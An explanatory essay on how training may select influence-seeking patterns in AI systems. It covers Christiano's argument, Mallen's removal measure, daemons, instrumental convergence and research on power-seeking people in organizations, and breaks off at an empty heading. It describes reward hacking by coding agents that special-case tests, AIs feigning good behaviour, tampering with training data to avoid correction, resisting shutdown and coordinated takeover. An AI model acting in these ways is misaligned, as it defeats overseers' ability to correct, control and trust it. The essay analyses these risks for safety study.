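# Influence-seeking patterns as self-reinforcing structures in machine learning systems

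## How training selects patterns, and three meanings of influence

An influence-seeking pattern is a part of a learned system that selects actions because they preserve or extend its own influence. The idea comes from AI safety research, where Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argued that such patterns tend to gain influence once they appear. "Pattern" is deliberately broad and covers a habit, a goal, a persona, a stored piece of text, or anything else in the system whose effect on behaviour can grow or shrink.

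The claim that learning systems amplify whatever is already ahead is often made alongside the claim that they favour patterns which seek influence. The first could easily be true even if the second is false. To test either, a reader needs some machine-learning vocabulary and a fixed meaning for "influence", a word this literature uses in at least three ways.

### From weights to a working agent

A language model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A procedure called gradient descent, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. The computer measures the model's error on some examples, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If a weight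 is 0.50, the slope of the error with respect to that weight is 2, and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Training repeats this step many times.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a model needs something like the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. Pretraining therefore gives a model many patterns before any training with rewards begins.

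Later stages of training turn the predictor into something useful. The example throughout will be a coding agent, which receives a bug report and a body of code, reads and edits files, runs commands, then submits a change. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and published the full training recipe. They first fine-tuned an open model to imitate successful attempts by two other models. This raised its success rate on a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from below 10% to 57.8%.

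The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Here the model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An action may be a single token or a larger step, such as running a command. Each scored attempt at a task is an episode, and the score is the reward. Song and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the submitted change passed every test and 0 if it did not, with a reduced reward for attempts that ran out of time or steps. This stage raised the success rate from 57.8% to 61.4%.

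Their agent made four attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other three. Suppose such an agent can read the tests. Its first attempt repairs the bug. Its second recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without fixing the bug. The other two fail. Each passing attempt scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 above the average of the other three, and each failing attempt scores 2/3 below it. Gradient descent then makes the actions in both passing attempts more probable, with the same weight on each. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) makes the general point that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

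Deployment is the period when the finished model does useful work, either inside the company that made it or for customers. The line between training and deployment is blurry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers often collect feedback and continue to fine-tune the model after release.

### Selection without a selector

Those four attempts went through selection, which requires variants and a process that keeps or strengthens some of them according to their effects. Nobody has to want the result. The engineer who wrote the tests wanted working code, but the trick of returning memorised answers still became more common.

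The arithmetic is simplest in a population. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

Δq = q(w − 1)

where q is a variant's share of the population and w is its growth relative to the average. Take a population of programs in which 20% use the trick and leave two copies each, while the other 80% leave one. The average is 1.2 copies, so w for the trick is 2/1.2, or about 1.67, and its share rises from 20% to about 33%.

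A model in training, however, is a single set of weights, not a population. Frank handles this by letting the variants cluster ever more closely around their average. In the limit, the change in the average becomes a change to a single set of weights, and the statistical link between traits and success becomes the slope that gradient descent follows. This mathematical correspondence is real, but it doesn't show which patterns training will favour. Frank's law divides any change into parts, and it would hold equally for a training process that favoured honest repairs and for one that favoured tricks.

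For that, one has to look at how reward reaches a pattern. Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes the route in simple reinforcement learning. Reward strengthens the actions in an episode, and because gradient descent does the strengthening, it also strengthens the computations inside the network that made those actions likely. A pattern thus gains or loses according to the behaviour that it produces. (Its fitness, in this vocabulary, is how strongly that behaviour causes its own selection.)

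Training can't select a variant that never appears. Mallen suggests that many current models finish training without learning certain tricks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Developers can also deliberately prevent a variant from appearing. Song and colleagues, for example, disabled two version-control commands that might have shown their agent the official fix.

A trick can be common without making an attempt more likely to pass. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team reviewed attempts by one of its coding models on training problems. In 30% of the attempts, the model had tailored its work to the visible tests. Those attempts passed 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The model retrieved a ready-made solution in about 4% of attempts, and these passed 72% of the time. On these figures, selection worked against tailoring and favored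 retrieval. The comparison is rough, though, because a model may tailor its work mostly on hard problems, where it would have failed anyway. A training procedure that compares attempts at the same problem could still reward tailoring.

### Measuring influence by removal

If selection hands out influence, there should be some way to say how much of it a pattern has. Mallen proposes to remove the pattern and see how far the model's action probabilities move. In a given context,

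influence = KL(model with the pattern removed ‖ model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability under P times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart.

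Let the coding agent face a failing test with two options: repair the code, or special-case the test by returning the answer it expects. The intact model special-cases with probability 0.8 and repairs with probability 0.2. Without the special-casing habit, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the habit's influence in this context is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) = −0.21 + 1.35 ≈ 1.15

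Earlier in training, when the habit was weaker, the intact model special-cased with probability 0.2, and removing the habit again lowered this to 0.1. The same calculation gives about 0.04. The habit gained influence between those two points, and this is all Mallen means by saying that training selected it.

The measure depends on context. Where the agent has no test to read, removing the habit may change nothing, in which case its influence is zero. If readable tests are available in a quarter of the agent's work, the habit's influence averages about 0.29 overall. Mallen counts a pattern as highly influential when it shifts probabilities substantially across many contexts.

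The formula is more an illustration than a working tool. A researcher might remove a pattern by setting certain weights to zero or erasing one direction in the network's internal activity, but Mallen concedes that such operations don't clearly correspond to anything meaningful. The formula can also give misleading results when patterns back each other up. If two separate habits both lead to special-casing, removing either one may change little, so each will look unimportant even though together they control the outcome. Still, the formula defines influence precisely, as a fact about cause and effect inside a model. A pattern can have any amount of this influence without seeking anything.

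### Three meanings of influence

What the removal test measures is **influence on behaviour**: how much the model's own actions depend on the pattern.

A narrower meaning is **influence in deployment**, the pattern's hold over the work that the AI does once people put it to use. The removal test still applies, but only the contexts of deployment count. A habit that dominates training can have none of this influence, because the company may release a different version of the model, or because customers' code may contain no tests to exploit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, describes a motive aimed at exactly this, a "deployment influence seeker", which favours whatever will make it the pattern doing the work after release. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

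The third meaning is **power in the world**, that is, control over people, money, computers or institutions outside the model. Christiano's opening examples of organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth suggest this everyday sense. A few lines later, he uses the same word for policies that do well in machine-learning training.

A pattern can have influence in some of these senses but not others. For example, the coding agent has a habit of closing every bracket it opens, an example Mallen also uses. Almost every program the agent writes would break without this habit, and if the company releases the agent, the habit will shape the code of every customer. It therefore has enormous influence both on the agent's behaviour and in deployment, but it involves no goal beyond closing the next bracket. Similarly, the special-casing habit leads to passed tests without requiring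 any information about the company, its servers or the habit's own survival.

Another agent might pass tests to get access to the company's servers, which it gains on release. During training it may submit exactly the same changes as the agent with the simple habit and earn the same reward. Mallen's *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Developers can't tell which agent they have from a high reward, or from a large score on the removal test, which measures how much a pattern matters but not what it is for.

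Mallen calls a pattern an X-seeker if it favours the actions it expects to lead to X. This is a model of the system's inputs and outputs, and it doesn't imply that the network contains a component resembling a desire. The definition is broad enough to describe any behaviour, including closing brackets. Whether a pattern seeks power in the world therefore depends on what it would do when the actions that lead to power differ from those that serve its other apparent aims.

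### Where the argument slips

Using "influence" for three different things makes it easy to make a bad argument that training selects for patterns that seek control over people and resources. The argument is that training gives more influence to whatever scores well, so it selects for influence, and influence is control over people and resources.

The first premise is roughly true if "influence" means influence on behaviour. The second step is true only by definition, because "selection" here just means a gain in that kind of influence. Every pattern that survives training has some of it, including the one for brackets, so we can't infer from it what any pattern seeks. The third step uses "influence" in a different sense, so the premises don't support the conclusion's suggestion of danger.

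Confusing these meanings can also make a pattern seem safer than it is. A habit that doesn't seek power can still do harm, because a pattern can have effects in the world that it doesn't aim at. For example, special-cased code in a payment system could lose a great deal of money even if nothing in the model that wrote it seeks power.

Even the step from influence in deployment to power in the world needs its own argument. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen notes that wanting to do the AI's work in deployment, even the most crucial work, isn't clearly ambitious enough to motivate disempowering humanity. The earlier *Fitness-Seekers* still gives a reason to worry: a pattern that seeks to stay in use might take total power if it could, because it would then no longer risk removal. This links the two meanings, but only for a system that is capable enough to take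 power and whose goals either extend that far or come to do so.

Christiano also offers a more general connection. A policy that seeks influence, and understands the world well enough to plan for it, has a reason to perform well in training, because good performance is a way to get influence. This argument applies only to policies that plan, so it doesn't cover the bracket habit or similar patterns. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such a planner.

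## The argument that influence-seeking patterns gain ground

Christiano's reasons for expecting such planners, and for expecting them to spread, take up the second half of *What failure looks like*. (The first half describes a slower failure, in which society gets ever better at pursuing whatever it can easily measure.) He wrote it as an informal story, but the argument comes apart into five premises:

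1. Training searches over a great many policies and refines whichever ones perform well on some objective. People then deploy the results.
2. If progress continues, some of these policies will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals.
3. An influence-seeking policy with that understanding would score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence.
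4. Many different goals would lead a policy to seek influence, while few match the goal that its developers intended.
5. Once an influence-seeking policy has survived training, people will find it very hard to remove.

If all five conditions hold, influence-seeking patterns will tend to appear, gain ground and eventually dominate the behaviour of large systems, unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. Christiano means the argument to apply well beyond neural networks. He thinks the concern is the same whether the trial and error is gradient descent or engineers tinkering with an automated company.

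### How much each premise carries

The premise that an influence-seeker would score well implies only that training won't weed it out for doing bad work, not that it has an edge over a policy that simply does the job. The coding agent that passes tests to reach the company's servers may submit the same repairs as one that just wants to do what users ask. When it does, gradient descent doesn't strengthen one motive more than the other. In Frank's equation, two variants that grow at the same rate keep the shares they started with.

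Imperfect scoring could give influence-seeking patterns an edge. If the tests or graders reward things the developers didn't want, a policy that pursues the score will beat one that does what they intended. Christiano relies more on a counting argument, that influence-seeking goals fill much more of the space of possible policies than the intended goal does. This argument has force only if training tends to produce the most numerous kinds of policy.

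The premise about understanding the world seems more likely to hold. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that AI agents already meet many of the conditions for power-seeking that concern agency and motivation, such as making plans and carrying them out. He expects later systems to meet the rest more or less by default, because companies want AI that can finish a week-long project or run a business. He finds it much less clear that seeking power would then be the best choice by such a system's own standards.

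Removal is hard, on Christiano's account, because the obvious remedy changes what an influence-seeker has reason to do. When developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Correction can backfire too. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano imagined an AI that runs warehouse logistics and replaces the delivery figures that its developers will later train on. They notice, repair the problem and add the episode to the training data as an example of bad behaviour. The next model could learn to leave the figures alone. It could also learn that, if it tampers, it must make sure nobody can ever add such an example again. Both lessons fit the data equally well. (Christiano calls attempts at suppression "immune systems", and thinks they work only while the suppressor can outthink the pattern.)

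The warehouse AI cares about the numbers that developers use to score it. Christiano told Filan about another route, in which a network ends up wanting something arbitrary, such as a world with many paperclips. Such a network would want future networks to share its goal, and would do what people ask so that training produces more networks like it. He called this route "radically more speculative" than the warehouse one. That caveat applies to the 2019 argument, whose premise that many goals lead to influence-seeking describes the speculative route. In 2019 he judged that influence-seeking would very plausibly arise by default, without distinguishing between the two routes.

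### Whether good policies might come first

Christiano himself gives one reason for reassurance. Training modifies successful policies a little at a time rather than picking finished ones at random, so it may reach one that does roughly the right thing while its models are still too simple for influence-seeking to work well. A crude planner that tries to gain influence by scoring well will often misjudge what scores well, and will lose to a policy that just does the task.

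His answer is that training doesn't stop there. Eventually the models become sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to work. If their idea of the intended goal is still imperfect by then, a slightly better idea of the goal or slightly more influence-seeking would improve their score equally. Take a coding agent that writes working code but hasn't learned that its developers also want clear comments. It could learn that they value comments, or it could acquire a slight tendency to work out what graders reward, because high grades keep it in use. Either change produces the comments and raises the score.

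The reply is a good one, but it depends on the model still having room to improve its score. As the model's idea of the goal improves, both changes can raise the score less, and in a model that already does what its developers want, influence-seeking could add almost nothing. Even when there is room to improve, influence-seeking has no advantage if the two changes are "equally good". The reply also assumes that weak influence-seeking helps. A weak tendency could lower the score by sometimes distracting the agent from the task. Training would then have to pass through a period of worse performance to reach the sophisticated version, and gradient descent is bad at that.

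On balance, Christiano was worried. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that developers would get influence-seeking behavior almost every time even if they made a concerted effort to steer the search away from it.

### The earlier idea of optimization daemons

Christiano said that none of these concerns were new, and described his scenario as an instance of "optimization daemons". The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a mailing-list message that Wei Dai wrote in December 2003. The fullest early statement is Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which probably dates from 2016. A daemon is an optimizer that arises because another process has optimized a system very hard. The standard example is humanity. Natural selection worked on DNA for so long that the DNA came to specify brains, which could make their own plans. At first those brains pursued goals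 that correlated with reproduction. Later they began sharing ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and their goals no longer matched the spread of their genes.

Arbital lists several ways to avoid creating a daemon in AI, any one of which would be enough. The optimization could be too weak to create one. The space it searches could be too limited to contain one, as with a small network that can't run general programs. An AI that optimizes other systems could understand the danger and avoid it, or could create only subordinate systems that share its goals and safety features. The first two seem least available for modern language models, because their developers want general reasoning and train intensively to get it.

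The evolutionary example supports only part of Christiano's argument. It shows that a blind selection process can produce planners with goals of their own. But although natural selection favored the spread of genes for billions of years, the planners it produced mostly don't try to spread their genes, and many use contraception. Selection for spreading can therefore produce creatures that care about other things, some of which happened to help genes spread in the past.

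Christiano's *Open question* (2018) introduces the link between surviving and performing well. He imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well so far, then using it to predict the future. The search might find a planner that predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may start making "predictions" that serve its own ends. Jessica Taylor had described a similar case in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), which mostly restates points Christiano had made. In her example, an agent wants a rocket that can reach Neptune, so it simulates an alien civilisation and asks how the aliens would build one. The aliens may well provide a rocket that flies but also advances their values.

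Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of those programs would contain whole worlds with agents in them. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the core of the argument is that those agents would try to influence the predictions and would succeed. The post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* questions whether the argument makes sense at all. Even if it does, the result wouldn't carry over directly to a trained network, because nobody can run every possible program.

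*Open question* also contains an argument against daemons that bears on the 2019 premises. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and the answer is always yes. A smaller program could skip the question and just predict well, so a search that selected only for efficient computation should favour the smaller program. Christiano suspected that this was right but couldn't prove it, partly because the daemon's reasoning may be so entangled with the useful work that no efficient procedure could separate them. He also thought the question had little direct practical importance, because almost all realistic training favours simple programs as well as fast ones, and a planner with a short description may require a great deal of computation. Still, influence-seekers have to do extra computation that direct policies avoid.

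Christiano's 2019 post extended the idea beyond daemons, which arise inside one optimization process, to influence-seeking patterns that may be spread across many systems and institutions, each gaining influence by doing ordinary useful work.

### From useful service to correlated failure

Early in the scenario, influence-seeking systems are useful. They sell services that people want, give sensible policy advice so that people consult them more often, and help their users feel happy. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. People broadly understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and reducing it costs money. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a stronger response.

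Eventually society depends on these systems so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. At that point, a system may do better by securing influence in the aftermath of a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, the disruption pushes others into situations unlike anything in their training, and the failures cascade. The breakdown could also happen without visible destruction, for example if generals give an order and the automated army ignores it.

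In 2019 Christiano said little about why so many systems would fail at once, beyond the shock itself. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, in which each participant's best move depends on what the others will do. Suppose a hundred AI systems run a country's infrastructure and any sixty could seize control together. A system that expects to act alone should behave, because the others would stop it, but it may do better by joining if it expects fifty-nine others to do the same. Both situations are stable. However, a war that knocks out human oversight might lower the number needed from sixty to twenty, and a handful of early defections could then convince the rest that it was time to act.

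Selection could explain why many influence-seeking systems exist, but it doesn't explain why they would act together. The systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a breakdown, and might police the others to prevent one. But they might also expect people to take their influence back eventually, which would give them a reason to act sooner. Which incentive is stronger depends on how similar the systems' goals are and whether they could trust one another after a breakdown. Models trained in similar ways may share the same flaw, which makes them more likely than unrelated agents to fail together.

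Christiano put the probability of the outcomes in his talk in the tens of percent, rather than calling them very likely. He also thought that if the underlying problems were real, researchers would probably see clear experimental evidence of them before any catastrophe. But he foresaw difficulty in how people would react to that evidence. It takes some imagination to connect a model wrecking a server with the loss of a country, and developers might just train the next model not to wreck servers.

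### How instrumental convergence differs

In a better-known argument, Omohundro (2008) reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to get more computers and energy, because they would let it play more or better chess.

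*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as survival, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom thought that keeping its goals unchanged could matter even more to a software agent than survival, since an agent that can copy itself may not care what happens to any one copy. He disliked calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, for example, and we wouldn't normally call that a drive.

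Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent with a given goal would do, while the selection argument concerns which patterns end up in control. The two arguments rest on different assumptions about the world.

Instrumental convergence requires a fairly coherent planner. According to Carlsmith, the system's plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also consider plans that involve seizing power, and care about outcomes far enough ahead to make use of that power. Even then, the incentive to seek power has to outweigh everything else the system cares about. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. The money would be useful to her whatever her goals are, but she may still decide against stealing it because she likes her job, dislikes lying or fears getting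 caught.

Selection requires only variants and something that retains the successful ones, so it can work without a planner. A chain letter with instructions to send ten copies to friends can spread through a city while a less demanding letter disappears. Selection fully explains the chain letter's success, and instrumental convergence doesn't apply because the letter has no goals and can't foresee anything. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the opposite case, where instrumental convergence can apply without selection. If an engineer builds one robot, gives it a fixed goal, and never copies or retrains it, there are no variants to select among, but the robot may still resist being switched off.

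Christiano's argument combines selection with instrumental convergence. In 2019 he told a reader that he worried mostly about influence-seeking that emerges through selection, and less about a system that is given a goal and then finds influence useful. Yet two of his premises draw on instrumental convergence. One is that a policy scores well because it understands that scoring well wins influence. The other is that many goals lead to influence-seeking because influence serves many goals. Without systems that plan, his argument reduces to the more general claim that whatever spreads becomes more common. That claim covers chain letters and trained habits, but it wouldn't predict the ending of his story.

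Omohundro distinguishes evolution and markets, which put pressure only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, from an agent that examines itself, which can prepare for threats that haven't yet arisen. Selection in training is similarly limited to what has already happened. No training run has ever rewarded a model for good behaviour that ended in a successful takeover of society, so training can't have selected that sequence for its results. A pattern that behaves well for years and then defects at the first safe opportunity must either have foreseen the opportunity, in which case selection produced at most the ability to plan, or have a simpler motive that happens to produce the same behaviour when conditions change.

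### Whether the claim is a tautology

Christiano opens his argument by claiming that patterns which seek to expand their influence will tend to increase it. A sceptic can fairly ask whether this claim is circular. If an influence-seeking pattern is just one that gains influence, the claim is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it and it gives no reason to worry.

Defining seeking and gaining separately solves this problem. A pattern has gained influence if its score on the removal test rises between two points in training. It seeks influence if it would switch to a different action when that action served its influence better. An experimenter could check this by changing which action leads to influence while keeping the task the same.

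The bracket-closing habit gains a great deal of influence without seeking it. A pattern can also seek influence and lose it. For example, a coding agent could spend half of its allotted steps looking for a way to copy itself to another machine, and run out of steps before it has fixed the bug. The training procedure would then give it a low reward, and gradient descent would weaken whatever led to the search. Because seeking influence can fail, the claim that it tends to succeed is not true by definition.

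A policy that already has a goal, such as making paperclips, predicts that a good score will keep it in place, so it does the task well. Gradient descent then strengthens the computations that produced the good work, including those that made the prediction. A related objection is that this argument is circular, since the policy earns reward because it expects reward to bring influence, and has influence because it earned reward. But these two steps happen at different times, so they form a feedback loop. Something outside the loop still has to produce the first policy that has a goal and understands enough to act on it.

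The remaining empirical claim, which is narrower than Christiano's opening sentence, is that seeking influence causes a pattern to gain influence, and does so more effectively than rival motives would. Causation matters because a pattern may seek influence and gain it for some other reason. If an influence-seeking agent is also better at debugging, training will strengthen it because of the debugging, and an agent with the same skill and no interest in influence would have done just as well. The comparison with rivals matters because influence is a share, so a pattern increases its share only by gaining more than its rivals do. Those rivals include a motive to do what the developers intended, a motive to earn reward, and a bundle of narrow habits that together get the work done.

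Small differences in copying rates can decide whether influence-seekers gain ground. Suppose that they make up 10% of a population and leave 5% more copies than their rivals in each round. After fifty rounds, they make up about 56%. If they instead leave 5% fewer copies, because planning for influence takes effort or sometimes exposes them, they fall below 1%. If there is no difference, they stay at 10%, apart from chance. The five premises don't determine which case holds, and it could vary between settings. Seeking influence gives little advantage beyond doing the work where a reliable test determines every score, but it may give a large one where people grant influence based on impressions.

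## How organizations select people and factions that seek power

Companies, parties and governments often give people influence because of the impressions they make, so if influence-seekers have an advantage anywhere, they should have one there. Christiano's comparison of influence-seeking patterns to corrupt bureaucrats in *What failure looks like* is persuasive partly because most people can think of a ruthless boss. But a ruthless boss could have got the job in several ways, not all of which support his argument.

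Ambitious people may apply for posts more often (self-nomination). Those who make appointments may favor their qualities (preference). Or someone who already holds an office may use it to keep that office or win a bigger one (entrenchment). Entrenchment is the only one of the three that is self-reinforcing in the strict sense, because a person's existing influence causes them to keep or gain influence.

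Suppose that 10% of a company's staff badly want power, and that they apply for management posts at three times the rate of everyone else. They will make up 25% of applicants and, if the company picks at random, about 25% of new managers each year. A preference for such people would raise that share, but it wouldn't keep rising. Now suppose that managers can stay on, and that each year 90% of the power-seekers keep their posts, compared with 70% of the others, because they work to become hard to replace. With the same applicants and random selection, the power-seekers' share of all managers rises over the years and levels off at 50%.

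In a tall hierarchy, a modest advantage in promotion can have a large effect because it applies at every rung. If an organization fills each rung from the one below, and power-seekers are always three times as likely as others to be promoted, their share rises from 10% on the bottom rung to 25% on the next, then 50%, then 75%. This can happen even if nobody uses their office to get ahead.

### Four theories of how power concentrates

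The economist Friedrich Hayek's chapter "Why the Worst Get on Top", in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), is mainly about self-nomination and preference in totalitarian states. A would-be dictator needs a large and united following, and Hayek thought the easiest to assemble would be people with simple tastes and few firm convictions, who could agree more readily on hating an enemy than on any positive programme. Once in power, the regime needs officials who will do cruel things on request. Decent people turn down those jobs, which then go to people without scruples. The argument gives little reason to expect the worst people to rise where the work doesn't call for cruelty.

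The sociologist Robert Michels was more interested in entrenchment. His *Political Parties* (1911) examined Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, because they were committed to democracy and so should have been the least likely to develop a ruling clique. He argued that they developed one anyway. A mass party can't gather its members to run its daily business, so it hires full-time officials. Those officials learn how the party works, and they control its newspapers, its money and the agenda of its meetings. Most members are busy, and many are grateful to the officials. Challengers need the leaders' help to be heard, and the leaders can absorb the most able of them into the clique.

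William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) applies a similar idea to budgets. The head of a government bureau usually gains pay, status and discretion as its budget grows. The bureau also knows what its work costs, while the legislature funding it often doesn't. Suppose the first safety inspection is worth $100 to the public, each further one is worth $1 less, and each costs $40. The public would do best with about 60 inspections. A bureau that can make the legislature one take-it-or-leave-it offer can get about 120, where the losses on the last 60 cancel the gains on the first 60.

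Selectorate theory explains why supporters stay loyal to a bad leader. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) distinguishes the winning coalition, whose support a leader needs, from the selectorate, the larger pool of people who could belong to one. Suppose a leader needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. A supporter who helps a challenger win has only about a 1% chance of a place in the next coalition, so she has good reason to stay loyal even if the country is doing badly. If the leader needs 500 of the 1,000, her chance is about 50%. The leader also has to divide private rewards among 500 people, and so may spend less by keeping support through policies that benefit everyone.

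The theories of entrenchment suggest that office gives almost anyone, not only the power-hungry, a reason to seek more influence, and often the means to get it. Michels thought that sincere socialists would come to identify the party's interests with their own position, and a bureau head who cares only about safety may also want a bigger budget. Selectorate theory assumes that every leader wants to stay in office and is meant to explain which ones succeed. So in human organizations, the most self-reinforcing pattern has the least to do with selecting people who already wanted power.

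### How much ambition and ruthlessness help people rise

Power-seeking is hard to measure, so psychologists have mostly studied this question through personality traits that go with it, such as narcissism and psychopathy. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance combined with a need for admiration. Psychopathy, at the levels found in ordinary workplaces, combines boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy. Neither trait is the same as wanting influence, so the results bear on the argument only indirectly.

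Self-nomination for leadership correlates fairly strongly with narcissism. In *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021) cite a meta-analysis in which narcissism correlated at 0.51 with enjoying leadership and seeing oneself as a leader. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) In their own survey of 750 university students in Singapore, narcissism helped predict who planned to become a leader even after they accounted for extraversion. Machiavellianism, a cynical readiness to manipulate people, correlated with such plans at only 0.17. The survey measured stated plans, though, and many of the students may never apply for a leadership position.

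People who choose leaders tend to favor narcissistic candidates only slightly. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Emerging as a leader usually meant that others rated the person as leader-like after a group exercise. The correlation is roughly what would appear if 58% of the more narcissistic half of a group became leaders, compared with 42% of the other half.

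Even this small advantage seems to come from extraversion rather than narcissism itself. Narcissists tend to be extraverted (a correlation of 0.55), and extraverts tend to emerge as leaders (0.33). Multiplying the two gives 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 to be explained. Groups seem to pick outgoing people and get some narcissists along with them. The advantage may also fade with acquaintance, since it was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them for longer, although the margins of error overlap.

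Narcissists were about as effective as other leaders. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, the correlation between narcissism and leadership effectiveness was 0.03. When leaders rated their own effectiveness, the correlation was 0.29.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples on psychopathy and leadership. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. If promotion depended only on performance, they should have become leaders slightly less often than others. But the pattern differed between men and women. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to lead and slightly more effective, while women with them were less effective and about as likely to lead as other women. Much of the evidence on effectiveness comes from ratings by colleagues, who may judge men and women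 differently for the same behaviour.

Kennedy and colleagues add that psychopathy was linked to rank, speed of promotion and the number of leadership posts held, but not to peers' ratings of someone's potential to lead. Ruthless people may therefore do better with superiors than with peers. The effect is small, however, and in a release from Iowa State University (2018), Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

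Of these traits, Machiavellianism is probably the closest to influence-seeking, since it involves using people strategically. It also has the least consistent connection with success. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Marbut, Harms and Credé that covered 163 samples and more than 500,000 people. Machiavellians were not reliably promoted or held back, but they were more abusive toward subordinates, and the trait explained more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. A selection process can evidently do little to favor or screen out a trait that matters a great deal once someone is in charge.

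In the same meta-analysis, Machiavellian leaders who had been in post for a long time tended to be rated as more ethical, which is a possible sign of entrenchment. The researchers suggest that these leaders may have reshaped their organization's norms, but it is also possible that the ones with bad reputations had already left. Otherwise, these meta-analyses record who rises and how well they do, not who uses an office to hold on to it. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of workplace research on these traits, found that most studies survey people once and rely on self-reports. Such studies can't easily show whether ambition wins people power or power makes them more ambitious.

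### Choosing leaders by lot

Replacing competitive selection with chance is one way to find out what it does. *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (Haslam, McGarty and colleagues, 1998) reports two experiments in which small groups solved a survival problem. Groups with randomly chosen leaders did better than groups with systematically chosen leaders, and in the second experiment they also did better than groups with no appointed leader. According to the blog post *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*, the random leaders were chosen by alphabetical order of surname. The researchers suggest that systematically chosen leaders may assert their superiority and weaken the group's solidarity. That would be a harmful effect of being chosen, which is different from a tendency to choose people who want power.

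Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, studied the abuse of power more directly. They put 864 students into 144 groups of six and gave everyone a general-knowledge test. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became leader. In another third, a lottery chose the leader from all six members, and in the rest, a lottery chose from the three highest scorers. The leader then decided how to divide some money. An equal split gave everyone 210 units. A selfish split gave the leader 270 and each follower 130. The most selfish split gave the leader 370 and each follower 10, which reduced the group's total from 1,260 units to 420.

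The researchers estimated that, among leaders who overestimated their own test scores, 42.3% chose a selfish split after winning outright, compared with 32.4% after a pure lottery and 10.2% after a lottery among the top three. They conclude that selecting leaders partly by chance reduces hubris, because leaders who know they were lucky find it harder to believe that they are exceptional.

This result is weaker than it looks because the method of selection made no significant difference across all leaders. Underconfident leaders showed the opposite pattern, with 14.6% making a selfish choice after winning outright and 55.2% after the lottery among the top three. The researchers also measured confidence after telling participants who would lead, so winning may itself have affected which leaders counted as overconfident. Because a quiz decided the competition, the experiment couldn't test whether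 real contests favour people who want power. At most, it shows that how leaders are selected can affect whether they then act selfishly.

### What holds power-seekers back

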